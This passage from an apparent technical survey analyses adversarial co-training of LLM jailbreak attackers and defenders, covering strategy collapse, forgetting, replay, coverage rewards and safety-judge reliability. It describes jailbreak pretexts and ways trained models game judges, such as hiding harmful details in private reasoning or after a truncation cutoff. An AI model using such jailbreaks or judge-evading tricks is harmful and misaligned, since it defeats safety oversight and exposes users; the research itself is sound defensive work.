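Even a strong attacker can train a defender badly if it keeps using the same few kinds of attack. Policy gradients encourage this repetition because they make the attacks that currently work best more common and all others rarer. The defender then trains mostly on those few attacks and can lose its resistance to others it once blocked. Yu and colleagues call the attacker's problem strategy collapse and the defender's adversarial forgetting. They argue that each worsens the other, since training the defender on a narrow range of attacks reinforces the attacker's reliance on the same few.

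### How an attacker loses its alternatives

Suppose role-play attacks succeed 60 per cent of the time and flattery 50 per cent, and the attacker starts by using them equally. Under the natural policy gradient, the ratio of role-play to flattery grows by a factor of $e^{\eta\Delta}$ per step, where η is the learning rate and Δ is the difference in success rates. With η = 0.1, the ratio reaches $e^3$, or about 20 to 1, after 300 steps. Flattery then makes up less than 5 per cent of attacks, although it works nearly as well as role-play.

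If the defender then learns to block role-play, so that it succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, the attacker can recover. About 18 per cent of groups of four attacks still include some flattery, the update strongly reinforces it, and the two styles are equally common again after about 75 steps. But if the defender takes 1,000 steps to block role-play, the ratio of role-play to flattery has reached about 22,000 to 1. An attacker that rewrites 13,000 seeds will then more likely than not produce no flattery at all. Without any flattery to reward, training can't shift the attacker back to it, so the attacker keeps using role-play even though flattery would now work better.

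*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of stall in co-training for code security, where the attacker hides a weakness in a software change and the defender reviews it. The paper reports that a single attacker–defender pair settles on one strategy and both sides then stop learning. The defender's reward keeps rising after the attacker has stopped improving, so the training log looks healthy.

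### Two definitions

To measure collapse, Yu and colleagues sort attacks into a fixed set of strategies $\mathcal{B}$ and write *p* for the share of attacks in each. The attacker has collapsed if

$$\frac{H(p)}{\log|\mathcal{B}|}<\tau,\qquad H(p)=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b,$$

with most of the probability on a few dominant strategies. The left-hand side is 1 when the attacker uses every strategy equally often and 0 when it uses only one. The definition leaves the threshold τ open. A more intuitive version of the same quantity is $e^{H}$, the effective number of strategies, or how many equally common strategies would have the same entropy.

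For forgetting, they take the attacks $\mathcal{H}_{t_0}$ that broke the defender at step $t_0$ and run them against a later defender:

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big].$$

The defender has forgotten if *F* exceeds some tolerance above zero. This formula misses the most obvious kind of forgetting, in which the defender learns to resist an attack and then loses that resistance. If an attack works 60 per cent of the time at step 100, 5 per cent at step 200 and 60 per cent again at step 300, *F*(100, 300) is zero, because the formula compares the final defender with one that had not yet learned to resist. Subtracting the lowest success rate since step 100 from the final rate would give a rise of 55 points.

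### Where co-training keeps attacks varied, and where it doesn't

Liu and colleagues measured narrowing most clearly, using GPT-4o to sort attacks into a published list of 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, and kept writing about disinformation campaigns whatever the seed prompt asked for. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30 per cent. The effective number of tactics was 1.9 against the fixed defender and 4.6 under self-play. If these figures are the exponential of the entropy, $e^{H}$, which fits the 86.3 per cent, the normalised entropies are 0.18 and 0.43. The self-play attacker was therefore much more varied, but still far from using all 35 tactics evenly.

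Training against a changing defender did not by itself keep the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning step from self-play, the attacks were less varied than in any other version they compared, including the one with a fixed defender. In preliminary GPT-Red runs with one defender, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker collapse onto a narrow class of strategies, but in the controlled experiments described earlier it moved from one strategy to the next.

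MAGIC's attacker shows a different kind of decline. Yu and colleagues tested saved attackers on four models that neither MAGIC nor DACE had trained against, using 600 plain harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge. These are the average attack success rates in per cent:

| Attacker | Step 150 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 43.9 | 14.3 |
| DACE | 63.5 | 67.7 |
| Base model, with no attack training | 33.5 | 33.5 |

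Yu and colleagues attribute MAGIC's fall to collapse. But narrowing alone doesn't easily explain why the attacker ended up weaker than an untrained model on all four targets. Another possible explanation is the incentive to water down requests, described earlier, since a watered-down request would elicit little harmful output from any model.

The direct measurements of variety also suggest that collapse is only part of the explanation. Over the last 15 training steps, MAGIC's attacks fell into 45.8 per cent of DACE's 120 strategy categories, and DACE's into 88.3 per cent. Yet the entropies were 3.38 and 3.46, which correspond to 29 and 32 effective strategies. By Yu and colleagues' own definition, the two attackers were almost equally varied. DACE's attacker used about 50 more categories, but most of them rarely. All these figures come from single runs, and the two papers share several authors.

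The role-play example suggests why co-training has such different results. To move the attacker off its favourite attack, the defender has to block that attack while the attacker still produces alternatives, and at least one alternative has to work. If the defender learns too slowly, the alternatives disappear before the favourite is blocked. A defender that blocks everything also fails, because all attacks then earn the same low reward and the attacker has no reason to prefer a new one. Reasoning before writing may help by letting the attacker choose among plans, and Self-RedTeam's KL penalty may help by pulling its attacker back towards the variety of the starting model. The systems differ in too many other ways to say which of these factors matters most.

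### Why random wording doesn't help

A common remedy for narrowing in reinforcement learning is to keep the model's choice of tokens random. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two such methods on AdvGRPO's 14-billion-parameter attacker. One gives the attacker a bonus when the entropy of its first five tokens falls too low. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescales the update to balance tokens that would raise entropy against tokens that would lower it. Each attacker trained for 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1, so the experiment doesn't test the remedies against a defender that is also training.

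| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (Self-BLEU, lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Difference in meaning (embedding distance) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Without a remedy, the attacker nearly always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. OPEFO changed the phrasing, but the attacker kept the novel as its pretext. With the entropy bonus, the attacker also used screenplays, documentaries and training courses, which Bullwinkel and colleagues regard as variations on much the same strategy. The bonus lowered attack success by ten points, and raising its coefficient from 0.1 to 0.15 made the text incoherent.

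Token entropy is a poor guide to an attacker's strategic variety. At about 1 nat (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms) per token, a 200-token attack has about 200 nats of entropy. Choosing evenly among 35 tactics contributes only log 35, or about 3.6 nats. An attacker could therefore lose all its strategic variety while its token entropy fell by less than 2 per cent. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a useful reward has to measure strategies directly. They also suspect that the narrow attacks explain why their defender remained weak against "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks.

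### Paying the attacker for coverage

DACE has such a reward. Its 120 strategy cells combine 12 categories of harm, such as privacy violations or non-violent crime, with 10 styles, such as role-play, slang or hypotheticals. The attacker names its cell before writing each attack. An archive stores the attacks that succeeded, and the coverage reward depends on how much one more attack in that cell would raise the archive's entropy:

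$$R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{H(\text{archive with }x)-H(\text{archive})}{\text{largest gain available from any one cell}}\right).$$

Here is how it would work on a much smaller grid, with only three cells in total and 100 attacks in the archive:

| Cell | Attacks in archive | Entropy change from one more | Coverage reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 60 | −0.0039 | 0 |
| Hypotheticals | 30 | +0.0029 | 0.22 |
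| Slang | 10 | +0.0135 | 1 |

The raw changes shrink as the archive grows, so the formula divides them by the largest available gain. The coverage reward for the rarest cell is therefore always 1. A successful attack receives the full coverage reward, and a failed one receives half.

Giving failed attacks half the coverage reward matters most when the defender is winning. Suppose all four attacks on a seed fail and get the same game reward, but one belongs to the rarest cell and the others to overcrowded ones. Their coverage rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, which normalise to advantages of +1.73 for the unusual attack and −0.58 for each of the others. The attacker therefore keeps exploring when it would otherwise have stalled. The drawback is that an attack can gain a large advantage by being unusual without coming any closer to success.

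The attacker labels its own attacks, so it could also collect the bonus by naming a rare cell and then writing a familiar attack. Yu and colleagues checked for this by running a separate classifier on 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. The classifier's labels matched both parts of the attacker's label 94 to 96 per cent of the time, and the rate did not trend downward. The mislabelled attacks earned no more coverage reward than the rest.

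### Bringing old attacks back

To counter forgetting, DACE adds 32 archived attacks to every defender batch of 64 fresh ones. For each archived attack it keeps two counts, *s* for tests in which the attack worked and *f* for tests in which it failed. The attack's threat level is an unknown probability, and DACE describes it with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. With a uniform starting assumption, the distribution is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*), and its mean is

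$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

At the start of every round, DACE multiplies both counts by 0.9, so evidence about an older defender gradually loses weight. It then draws one random number from each attack's distribution and replays the 32 attacks with the highest draws. This method, called Thompson sampling, mostly picks attacks that have often worked, but it sometimes picks attacks with few tests because their wide distributions can produce a high draw.

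During a replay, the defender answers the attack four times. If any answer is unsafe, *s* rises by one, and otherwise *f* does. DACE removes an attack when its mean falls below 0.45 and its two counts add up to more than 2. An attack that the defender learns to resist might go through these steps:

| Event | *s* | *f* | Mean threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds and enters the archive | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
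| A new round begins | 0.9 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Replay: all four answers are safe | 0.9 | 1 | 0.49 |
| A new round begins | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| Replay: all four answers are safe | 0.81 | 1.9 | 0.38 |

DACE removes the attack after the second safe replay. If one answer in the first replay had been unsafe, the mean would instead have risen to 0.74.

Removing an attack therefore takes two sets of refusals, which can still happen by chance. An attack that works 10 per cent of the time has a 43 per cent chance of drawing eight safe answers in a row. The archive is good at keeping attacks that work often but less reliable at keeping those that work occasionally, which a user could still exploit by retrying.

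Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, use a simpler kind of replay in their Safety Self-Play system, in which one model plays both roles. When the defender scores below a threshold, the system stores the attack. When the attacker scores below a threshold, it stores the harmful goal, so the attacker also returns to requests it couldn't get past the defender. Each stored item has the priority

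$$(1-\bar r)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n+1}},$$

where $\bar r$ is its latest reward, *n* is how often the system has replayed it, *N* is the number of items in the pool and *c* is a constant. The first term favours failures and the second favours neglected items.

After a replay, the new reward overwrites the old one, and the system drops any item whose reward reaches the threshold. Yu and colleagues object that this treats one result as the truth. If the retest uses a single answer, an attack that works 30 per cent of the time has a 70 per cent chance of being dropped at its first replay. In DACE, the chance that the same attack fails in every answer across two rounds of four is about 6 per cent.

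Safety Self-Play cut the success rates of six outside attack methods against Qwen2.5-7B from between 39 and 95 per cent to 3 per cent or less. That comparison tests the whole system, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from replay.

### DACE with parts removed

Yu and colleagues did separate the two mechanisms, by training DACE without the coverage reward and then without replay. They also took 4,000 attacks archived around an early or late step and replayed them against the final defender of the same run:

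| Run | Cells covered at step 300 | Success of step-100 attacks | Success of step-300 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 100% | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| No coverage reward | 34.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| No replay | 99.1% | 24.5% | 12.8% |

Without the coverage reward, the archive covers about a third of the cells. Without replay, coverage stays high, but the oldest attacks work almost twice as often as the newest. This is the best evidence of forgetting in these experiments, because the older attacks come from a less trained attacker and should be easier to resist. With replay, the difference disappears. Some of this improvement may come from memorizing particular prompts, though, since the full system's defender had trained on attacks from the same archive.

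The two mechanisms also seem to reinforce each other. Attack success on WildJailbreak, in per cent, was as follows when every attacker had the list of strategies in its instructions:

| | No replay | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| No coverage reward | 19.3 | 15.0 |
| Coverage reward | 16.0 | 6.8 |

The coverage reward improves the result by 3.3 points without replay and 8.2 with it. This makes sense if an archive is more useful when its contents are varied. The list itself has almost no effect, since MAGIC scored 19.8 without it. Each cell in the table comes from one run. Over three seeds, the standard deviation was 1.6 points for MAGIC and 0.7 for full DACE, so the full system's lead is much larger than the variation between seeds, but the evidence that the coverage reward and replay interact is weaker.

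All the WildJailbreak figures above use the judge that supplied DACE's training reward. Under WildGuard, which had no part in that training, DACE scored 25.7 per cent and MAGIC 46.7. Under GPT-4o, DACE again scored 25.7 but MAGIC scored 26.2, which reduced DACE's lead to only half a point. The results are more favourable to DACE when automated attackers search against the finished defender. With GPT-4o as judge, DACE had a lower attack success rate than MAGIC for every attacker and base model, by an average of 4.3 points on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 11.3 on Llama. Attacks spread over several turns still succeeded against DACE's Qwen defender on 79.1 per cent of requests, compared with 85.4 per cent for MAGIC's.

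Yu and colleagues also present a cross-play matrix for DACE as a heatmap. Later attackers do better against every saved defender, and later defenders against every saved attacker, as in the invented example of steady progress. Attack success rates are between 1.56 and 3.44 per cent for pairs from the same round, and never exceed 1.88 per cent when the attacker is from an earlier round than the defender. These percentages match 5, 11 and 6 successes out of HarmBench's 320 plain requests. The consistent pattern is evidence against a cycle, but a difference of a few prompts between neighbouring cells means little. There is no matching heatmap for MAGIC, so the matrix can't show that replay or the coverage reward produced the pattern.

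DACE's defender has probably specialised partly in the attacker it trained against, since an attacker without that training broke it almost twice as often. DACE's final attacker succeeded on 5.3 per cent of the 600 requests, while the base model, with no attack training, succeeded on 10.3 per cent. Yu and colleagues instead take the low figure for their own attacker as a sign of a strong defence, because the same attacker does well against other models.

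### Several opponents at once

GPT-Red countered collapse by training the attacker against many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack. Suppose there are three defenders, each vulnerable to a different attack, which works against it 90 per cent of the time, while the other two attacks each work 10 per cent of the time. An attacker that uses only one attack averages about 37 per cent across the three defenders. One that identifies which defender it faces and uses the matching attack can reach 90 per cent, so the attacker now earns more reward by learning all three.

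This depends on two features of GPT-Red's training. First, the attacker can query the defender before submitting its final attack. Self-RedTeam's attacker writes one prompt without seeing any response, so it couldn't tell the defenders apart. Second, the defenders must have different weaknesses. If one attack worked 85 per cent of the time on all of them, learning the other attacks would raise the attacker's success rate by only five percentage points.

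Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders and tested the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to its targets. The researchers report that using many defenders improved diversity but give no figure, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with DACE's.

Pahwa and colleagues train a population of four policies on each side. Each policy is a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen base model. An adapter has about 0.1 per cent as many parameters as the base model, so eight policies take little more memory than one. While one side trains, the other side's four policies are frozen. The attacker's reward depends on the average performance of the four defenders, so a trick that fools only one of them earns little reward.

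Every 50 rounds, a tournament removes the weakest adapter on a side and replaces it with a randomly altered copy of a stronger one or a blend of two. An adapter's fitness combines its results against opponents with its distance from the nearest other adapter, measured on six features of how an attack hides its weakness. An adapter that wins slightly less often can therefore survive because it does something different. The variety bonus affects only survival, not the reward, so gradient updates don't optimize for it.

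When applied to jailbreaks, the method trained a guard model that cut attack success from 36.0 to 4.6 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent for WildGuard. A judge that had not supplied the training reward scored the attacks. This is a good result for the whole method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having a population, because the method also changes the baseline for each policy's reward.

### Mixtures of past opponents

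Replay and populations both have roots in game theory. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. Their current strategies may keep cycling, which is also a limitation of the results on regularised learners. The theorem also assumes an exact best response at every step, which no language-model trainer can compute.

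A simpler guarantee covers a single defender. Suppose it trains against a mixture of past attackers, in which attacker *i* supplies a share $w_i$ of the prompts, and its average ASR on the mixture is ε. Its ASR against any one of those attackers is then at most

$$\mathrm{ASR}_i\le\frac{\varepsilon}{w_i}.$$

If the defender fails 1 per cent of the time on average against 20 equally weighted attackers, it could still fail against one of them up to 20 per cent of the time. Giving more weight to the attackers that still succeed tightens this bound for those attackers, and DACE's Thompson sampling does this for individual prompts. The bound does not cover attackers outside the mixture.

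Mixtures also slow the defender's response to new attacks. Under equal weighting, the hundredth attacker supplies only 1 per cent of the prompts. DACE avoids this by reserving two-thirds of each batch for fresh attacks. Replaying old attacks requires 50 per cent more answers in the defender's phase, or about 25 per cent more per round.

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the weights more carefully. The procedure is:

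1. Build a cross-play matrix from all the saved attackers and defenders.
2. Treat the matrix as a small game and solve it for a mixture of attackers and a mixture of defenders.
3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of defenders, and a new defender against the mixture of attackers.
4. Add both to the collection and repeat.

In the earlier cyclic matrix, every defender was highly vulnerable to one of the three attackers. The solution to that game gives each attacker a weight of one-third, so the fourth defender would train against all three instead of only the latest. If the attackers write recognisably different prompts, one defender may learn to resist them all, which would end the cycle. But if resisting one attack weakens resistance to another, as in the two-number game, the best the developer can do is choose a saved defender at random for each conversation, which would hold each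 attacker to an average success rate of 40 per cent.

In a finite game, this procedure eventually reaches an equilibrium of the full game if the best responses are exact and the mixture is an equilibrium of the small game, though in the worst case it must first add every possible strategy. For language models, reinforcement learning supplies only an approximate best response, so a failure to find a better attacker may just reflect poor training. Filling in the matrix also takes a lot of computation. Twenty attackers and twenty defenders make 400 cells, which at 500 exchanges per cell means generating and judging 200,000 exchanges. The next pair adds 41 cells, and each new policy needs its own training run.

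AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described in 2019, used a more practical version called a league. Its main agents trained partly against their current selves and partly against frozen past copies, playing more games against the copies that beat them most often. Separate agents called exploiters trained only to find weaknesses, either in the current main agents or in the league as a whole. The league had no convergence guarantee, but it produced an agent that ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. Twelve agents trained for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, and the league grew to almost 900 saved players.

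The league periodically reset its exploiters to their starting weights. For a language-model attacker, a reset would restore strategies that policy gradients had nearly eliminated. In the role-play example, flattery would go from one attack in 22,000 back to one in two, so the attacker could test at once whether it works again. A saved attacker is more useful than a pool of saved prompts because it can apply an old strategy to requests the defender has never seen. A defender that has memorised the saved prompts can pass a replay test and still fail on new prompts in the same style.

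## Winning through the judge

DACE's archive holds the attacks that its judge counted as successes, so replay preserves any systematic errors in the judge's verdicts. Policy-gradient training also tends to exploit such errors, because it reinforces whatever earns reward. The attacker can earn more reward by changing what the request is about instead of improving the attack, and the defender can do so by writing something the judge misclassifies, even if the answer is no safer.

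### Attacks that leave the seed behind

Liu and colleagues track how often the judge puts a rewritten prompt in the same class as its seed, harmful or benign. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, its attacks kept succeeding, but this faithfulness rate dropped to about 60 per cent. Half the attacker's seeds are benign, so an attacker that turned every seed into a harmful request would still score 50 per cent. If all the harmful seeds stayed harmful, a rate of 60 per cent means the attacker turned four in five benign seeds into harmful requests.

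This drift follows from the reward. Benign seeds are hard to win with because the defender usually answers innocent questions. If *v* is the faithfulness bonus and *h* and *f* are as before, a faithful attack that loses earns −(*h* + *f*) + *v*, while an unfaithful one that draws out harmful content earns (*h* + *f*) − *v*. The unfaithful attack earns more whenever *v* is smaller than *h* + *f*. With MAGIC's values for *h* and *f*, *v* would have to exceed 1.5 to remove the incentive to drift.

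Self-RedTeam's instructions may add to the problem. They tell the attacker to win on benign seeds by tricking the defender into a harmful response while keeping the prompt benign. DACE's instructions call for a needless refusal or a false alarm, which a benign prompt can more plausibly provoke.

Even with a perfect faithfulness rate, the attacker's prompt could have nothing in common with the seed except its class. An attacker given a seed about explosives could write about disinformation and still collect the bonus. AdvGame gives the attacker stricter instructions. For a harmful seed, any answer to the rewritten prompt must also answer the seed. For a benign seed, any answer to the seed must also answer the rewritten prompt.

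This is still hard to apply. In one example from Paulus and colleagues, the attacker turned a harmful seed into a request for anonymised medical records for a study of a stop-smoking programme. On its own, the request is close to an ordinary research enquiry, and the defender's advice to contact the health authority and get ethics approval would be a good answer to it.

The way the reward combines the judge's success and fidelity scores also matters. If both range from 0 to 1, adding them gives an unfaithful attack that succeeds the same reward as a faithful one that fails, while multiplying them gives both zero. AdvGRPO multiplies by fidelity, and CHASE's reward is also multiplicative. But multiplication can still favor partial drift. A fully faithful attack with a success score of 0.3 gets a reward of 0.3, while one with a fidelity score of 0.5 and a success score of 0.9 gets 0.45.

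AdvGame uses a yes-or-no check that no amount of success can outweigh. The drawback is that the check does little to bring back an attacker that has already drifted, because the attacker learns from it only when one of its two prompts for a seed passes and the other fails. If 1 per cent of its prompts are faithful, that happens for about 2 per cent of seeds. When both prompts fail, training skips the seed.

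For prompt injection, a valid attack must also be an edit that a real outsider could have made. An attacker that could rewrite the user's own instructions would win easily and teach the defender nothing useful. GPT-Red therefore confines the attacker to places where an outsider could plausibly plant text, and gives invalid attacks zero reward. This discourages invalid attacks only if valid ones earn more on average, so the attacker has no reason to prefer valid attacks if those all earn zero too.

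### Answers the judge misreads

Self-RedTeam's judge would probably count nonsense in reply to a benign request as harmless compliance, which earns the full game reward. That reward doesn't measure the quality of an answer, although Liu and colleagues, in discussing the safety theorem, appeal to reward models that rate helpfulness as well as harm.

Quality did suffer in their experiments. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare a model's answers with those of a GPT-4-series model. After self-play, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. Training the defender alone on fixed attacks gave 22.5 per cent, so the learning attacker was not the cause. Self-play without private reasoning kept the win rate at 37.7 per cent under the same harmlessness and refusal rewards, so those rewards did not cause the decline by themselves, though they did not prevent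 it. Mixing in supervised training brought the win rate back to 38.1 per cent.

The judge does not receive the private reasoning, so a Self-RedTeam defender could write out harmful details while reasoning, refuse in its final answer, and lose no reward.

The attacker is unlikely to expose harmful answers that the judge misses, because its reward comes from the same judge. Suppose the judge misses most harmful answers in a language it handles poorly. When the defender gives a harmful answer in that language, the judge usually scores the exchange as a loss for the attacker, and training steers the attacker away from the prompts that led there. Co-training does tend to expose the judge's false alarms, because the attacker is rewarded for provoking them. The defender then learns to avoid them, usually by becoming more cautious.

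When the judge misses some harmful answers, the defender doesn't necessarily learn to give more of them. In Self-RedTeam, a plain refusal of a harmful prompt already earns the top reward, so the defender gains nothing by switching to a harmful answer that the judge misreads, though the reward doesn't discourage such answers either. The incentive is stronger when the reward favours engaging with a harmful prompt over refusing it. AdvGame's rubric for harmful seeds gives a refusal 3 to 5 points out of 10, and gives 6 or 7 to an answer that redirects the user but leaks minor operational details. A defender can therefore score higher by leaking these details than by refusing, even if the judge applies the rubric perfectly.

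### Should the attacker earn what the defender loses?

The same rubric makes the gibberish argument against zero-sum rewards concrete. It puts unreadable text in the lowest band, 0 to 2 points, together with direct answers to the harmful request. Taking the middle of each band gives these rewards on a harmful seed:

| Defender's answer | Defender's score | Attacker's reward, zero-sum | Attacker's reward, AdvGame |
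|---|---|---|---|
| Redirects to safe information | 9 | −9 | Low |
| Refuses flatly | 4 | −4 | Low |
| Gives the harmful content | 1 | −1 | High |
| Gibberish | 1 | −1 | Low |

Under the zero-sum rule, gibberish is as good for the attacker as a real jailbreak, so the attacker will learn whichever is easier to cause. Under AdvGame's swapped goals, the attacker can score well only by making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. (AdvGame trains on which of two answers wins, so only the order of these scores matters.)

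The objection is weaker against Self-RedTeam, because its judge would probably count gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt as neither harmful nor a refusal. With MAGIC's reward values, the attacker would then get −0.5, which is more than the −1.5 for a refusal but far less than the +1.5 for harmful content. On a benign prompt, gibberish would count as a win for the defender. So how well a zero-sum reward works depends on whether the defender gets the same score for useless answers as for dangerous ones.

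Liu and colleagues choose a zero-sum core because it lets them prove their theorem about safety at equilibrium, and Wang, Wang and colleagues also use opposed rewards in Safety Self-Play. Opposed rewards also have the practical advantage that the two models can't both gain from the same exchange, so they can't settle into a habit that earns both of them high scores from the judge. In AdvGame, both could score well, for example if the judge rated a vague, slightly leaky answer as both a decent deflection and decent compliance.

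The theorem, however, doesn't require the players' rewards to be exactly opposed. Suppose only harmful compliance gives the attacker its maximum reward on a harmful seed, and an equilibrium defender complies with some faithful rewrite of that seed. The attacker could earn the maximum by always sending that rewrite, so at equilibrium it must already be earning the maximum. The defender must then be complying with every attack it receives from that seed, but it would do better to deflect them, which contradicts the equilibrium. This version assumes the defender gives fixed replies and can tell harmful prompts from benign ones, and it ignores the KL penalties. Under these assumptions, AdvGame's rewards support the same conclusion as a zero-sum game.

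One drawback of swapping the goals is that AdvGame's attacker has no incentive to find prompts that reduce a model to gibberish, even though they expose a real fault. The fault matters little when users can only spoil their own conversations, but it matters more for an agent that reads other people's text, since an outsider could use it to stop the agent from working.

Paulus and colleagues claim that the zero-sum version would not produce a robust defender, but they report no experiment that changes only this part of the reward. The nearest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and the version of AdvGame that uses GRPO with scalar scores. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 41.1 per cent of the time against Self-RedTeam's Qwen defender and 22.3 per cent of the time against AdvGame's. The systems also differ in whether the attacker and defender share weights and in the judge used for training,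 so the result favours AdvGame's design as a whole but can't settle the dispute over zero-sum rewards.

### Scoring answers or comparing them

The evidence on how to question the judge is better. In the main version of AdvGame, the judge reads two answers side by side. Paulus and colleagues also trained a version in which the judge scored each answer separately and the higher score won. These are the results for the Qwen defender:

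| Test | Judged side by side | Scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, attack success | 8.5% | 30.8% |
| HarmBench, attack success | 4.7% | 14.1% |
| "Do Anything Now", attack success | 10.3% | 20.7% |
| Arena-Hard, a test of helpfulness (higher is better) | 61.3 | 56.3 |

The defender trained on separate scores was less safe and less useful, yet the validation rewards in that run looked better for both attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues take this as a sign that separate scoring is easier to exploit. They also point out that each run's rewards came from a different judge, so the reward curves are not comparable. Separate scores might instead be noisier, which would also produce a worse defender. Having each judge score both finished defenders would help distinguish the two explanations.

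The gap on WildJailbreak is about three times the typical chance difference between two runs, judging by AdvGRPO's variation across seeds, so it is probably real. A few very high scores distorting the updates can't explain it, because both versions passed on only the identity of the winner, so the gap must come from how well the judge picked winners.

The reported rewards also went up when Paulus and colleagues replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a weaker one of 7 billion parameters, the same size as the defender. They suspect exploitation here too.

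Side-by-side judging does not solve the problem in every case. In the GRPO version of AdvGame, it improved safety but noticeably reduced usefulness, and Paulus and colleagues kept scalar scores for their main GRPO results. Some biases also remain when the judge compares responses. A judge that prefers a certain style of evasion will still prefer it side by side.

### Testing with another judge

If a defender has only learned to score well with one judge, a different judge should rate it less safe. Liu and colleagues give three replies to the objection that Self-RedTeam made its gains this way.

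Their best reply was to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with another classifier, Qwen3Guard, in place of WildGuard, and score the result with WildGuard. If the original gains had come from overfitting to WildGuard, the switch should have worsened the scores. Instead, eight of eleven measures improved, and attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 48.9 to 44.1 per cent. The only two declines were in benign compliance, each of about one point or less.

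The second reply is that judges other than the training judge scored the automated attacks. For the same base model, Self-RedTeam training cut PAIR's success rate from 30.5 to 18.5 per cent and that of AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, from 55.5 to 33.6 per cent. Both rates fell by about 39 per cent in relative terms, close to the 43 per cent drop on WildJailbreak under the training judge.

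The third reply is weak. Liu and colleagues argue that four of the benchmarks, including XSTest and "Do Anything Now", use predefined labels rather than a guard model. But these labels classify the prompts, so something still has to decide whether each answer is harmful or a refusal. In their own description of the safety tests, a classifier does this. They also state that Self-RedTeam improves on all four benchmarks, but the trained Llama model got slightly worse on StrongREJECT.

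An outside check is available, because Paulus and colleagues tested the released Self-RedTeam model with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives attack success before and after training, in per cent:

| Test | WildGuard, by Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o, by Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 69.6 → 41.1 |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 27.8 → 16.1 | 31.6 → 16.8 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 30.3 → 17.9 | 38.6 → 22.0 |
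| "Do Anything Now" | 39.0 → 22.2 | 36.3 → 36.3 |

On the first three tests, the proportional improvement is about the same under both judges. On "Do Anything Now", one of the benchmarks in the third reply, the improvement disappears. Liu and colleagues average over three runs, while the released model comes from only one, which may explain part of that difference.

DACE's results depend more heavily on the judge. Yu and colleagues re-scored DACE with WildGuard and GPT-4o and compared it with MAGIC on six tests and two base models. DACE had the lower attack success rate in 22 of the 24 comparisons, tied one and lost one by a single prompt. The ranking therefore holds up well, but the size of the improvement doesn't. These are attack success rates for HarmBench's 320 plain requests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in per cent:

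| Defender | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard | GPT-4o, five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 6.6 | 25.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7 | 2.5 | 19.4 |
| MAGIC | 1.9 | 0.6 | 13.4 |
| DACE | 0.9 | 0.9 | 12.2 |

DACE's training cut harmful answers by 96 per cent as judged by Qwen3Guard, which supplied the training reward, but by just over half as judged by GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that DACE's near-zero rates of harmful answers do not hold under a different judge, and attribute them to scoring a model with the judge that trained it.

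Another of their experiments casts doubt on that explanation. They retrained DACE with WildGuard as the judge and scored it with Qwen3Guard. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 7.4 per cent, close to the 6.8 per cent Qwen3Guard gave the version trained with Qwen3Guard as the judge. WildGuard and GPT-4o both put that version at 25.7 per cent. Qwen3Guard is thus lenient towards these defenders even when it was not used to train them. Either it has a higher threshold for harm than the other two judges, or training against one classifier teaches a defender to write answers that another classifier also misclassifies.

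Results depend on the grading instructions as well as the choice of judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, DACE scored 12.2 per cent on the plain HarmBench requests under the five-point scale, but 6.2 per cent under the protocol of the main safety tests. That protocol cuts every answer to 512 tokens before grading, as the Self-RedTeam tests do. A defender that opened with warnings and gave the harmful details after the cutoff could pass under any judge, because every judge would receive the same shortened text.

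Changing the judge can't reveal errors that all the judges share. If two judges each miss 10 per cent of harmful answers and their errors are independent, only 1 per cent will get past both. If they miss the same answers, 10 per cent will get past both, and the judges' agreement will seem to confirm that those answers are safe. Yu and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that their judges are learned classifiers with correlated blind spots.

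A separate judge is most useful if it never supplies a reward. To check whether DACE's attacker labelled its strategies accurately, Yu and colleagues used a classifier that was not part of the reward. Otherwise, the attacker would have learned to exploit that classifier's mistakes too. The classifier's errors could still make their estimate less accurate, but training could not amplify those errors.

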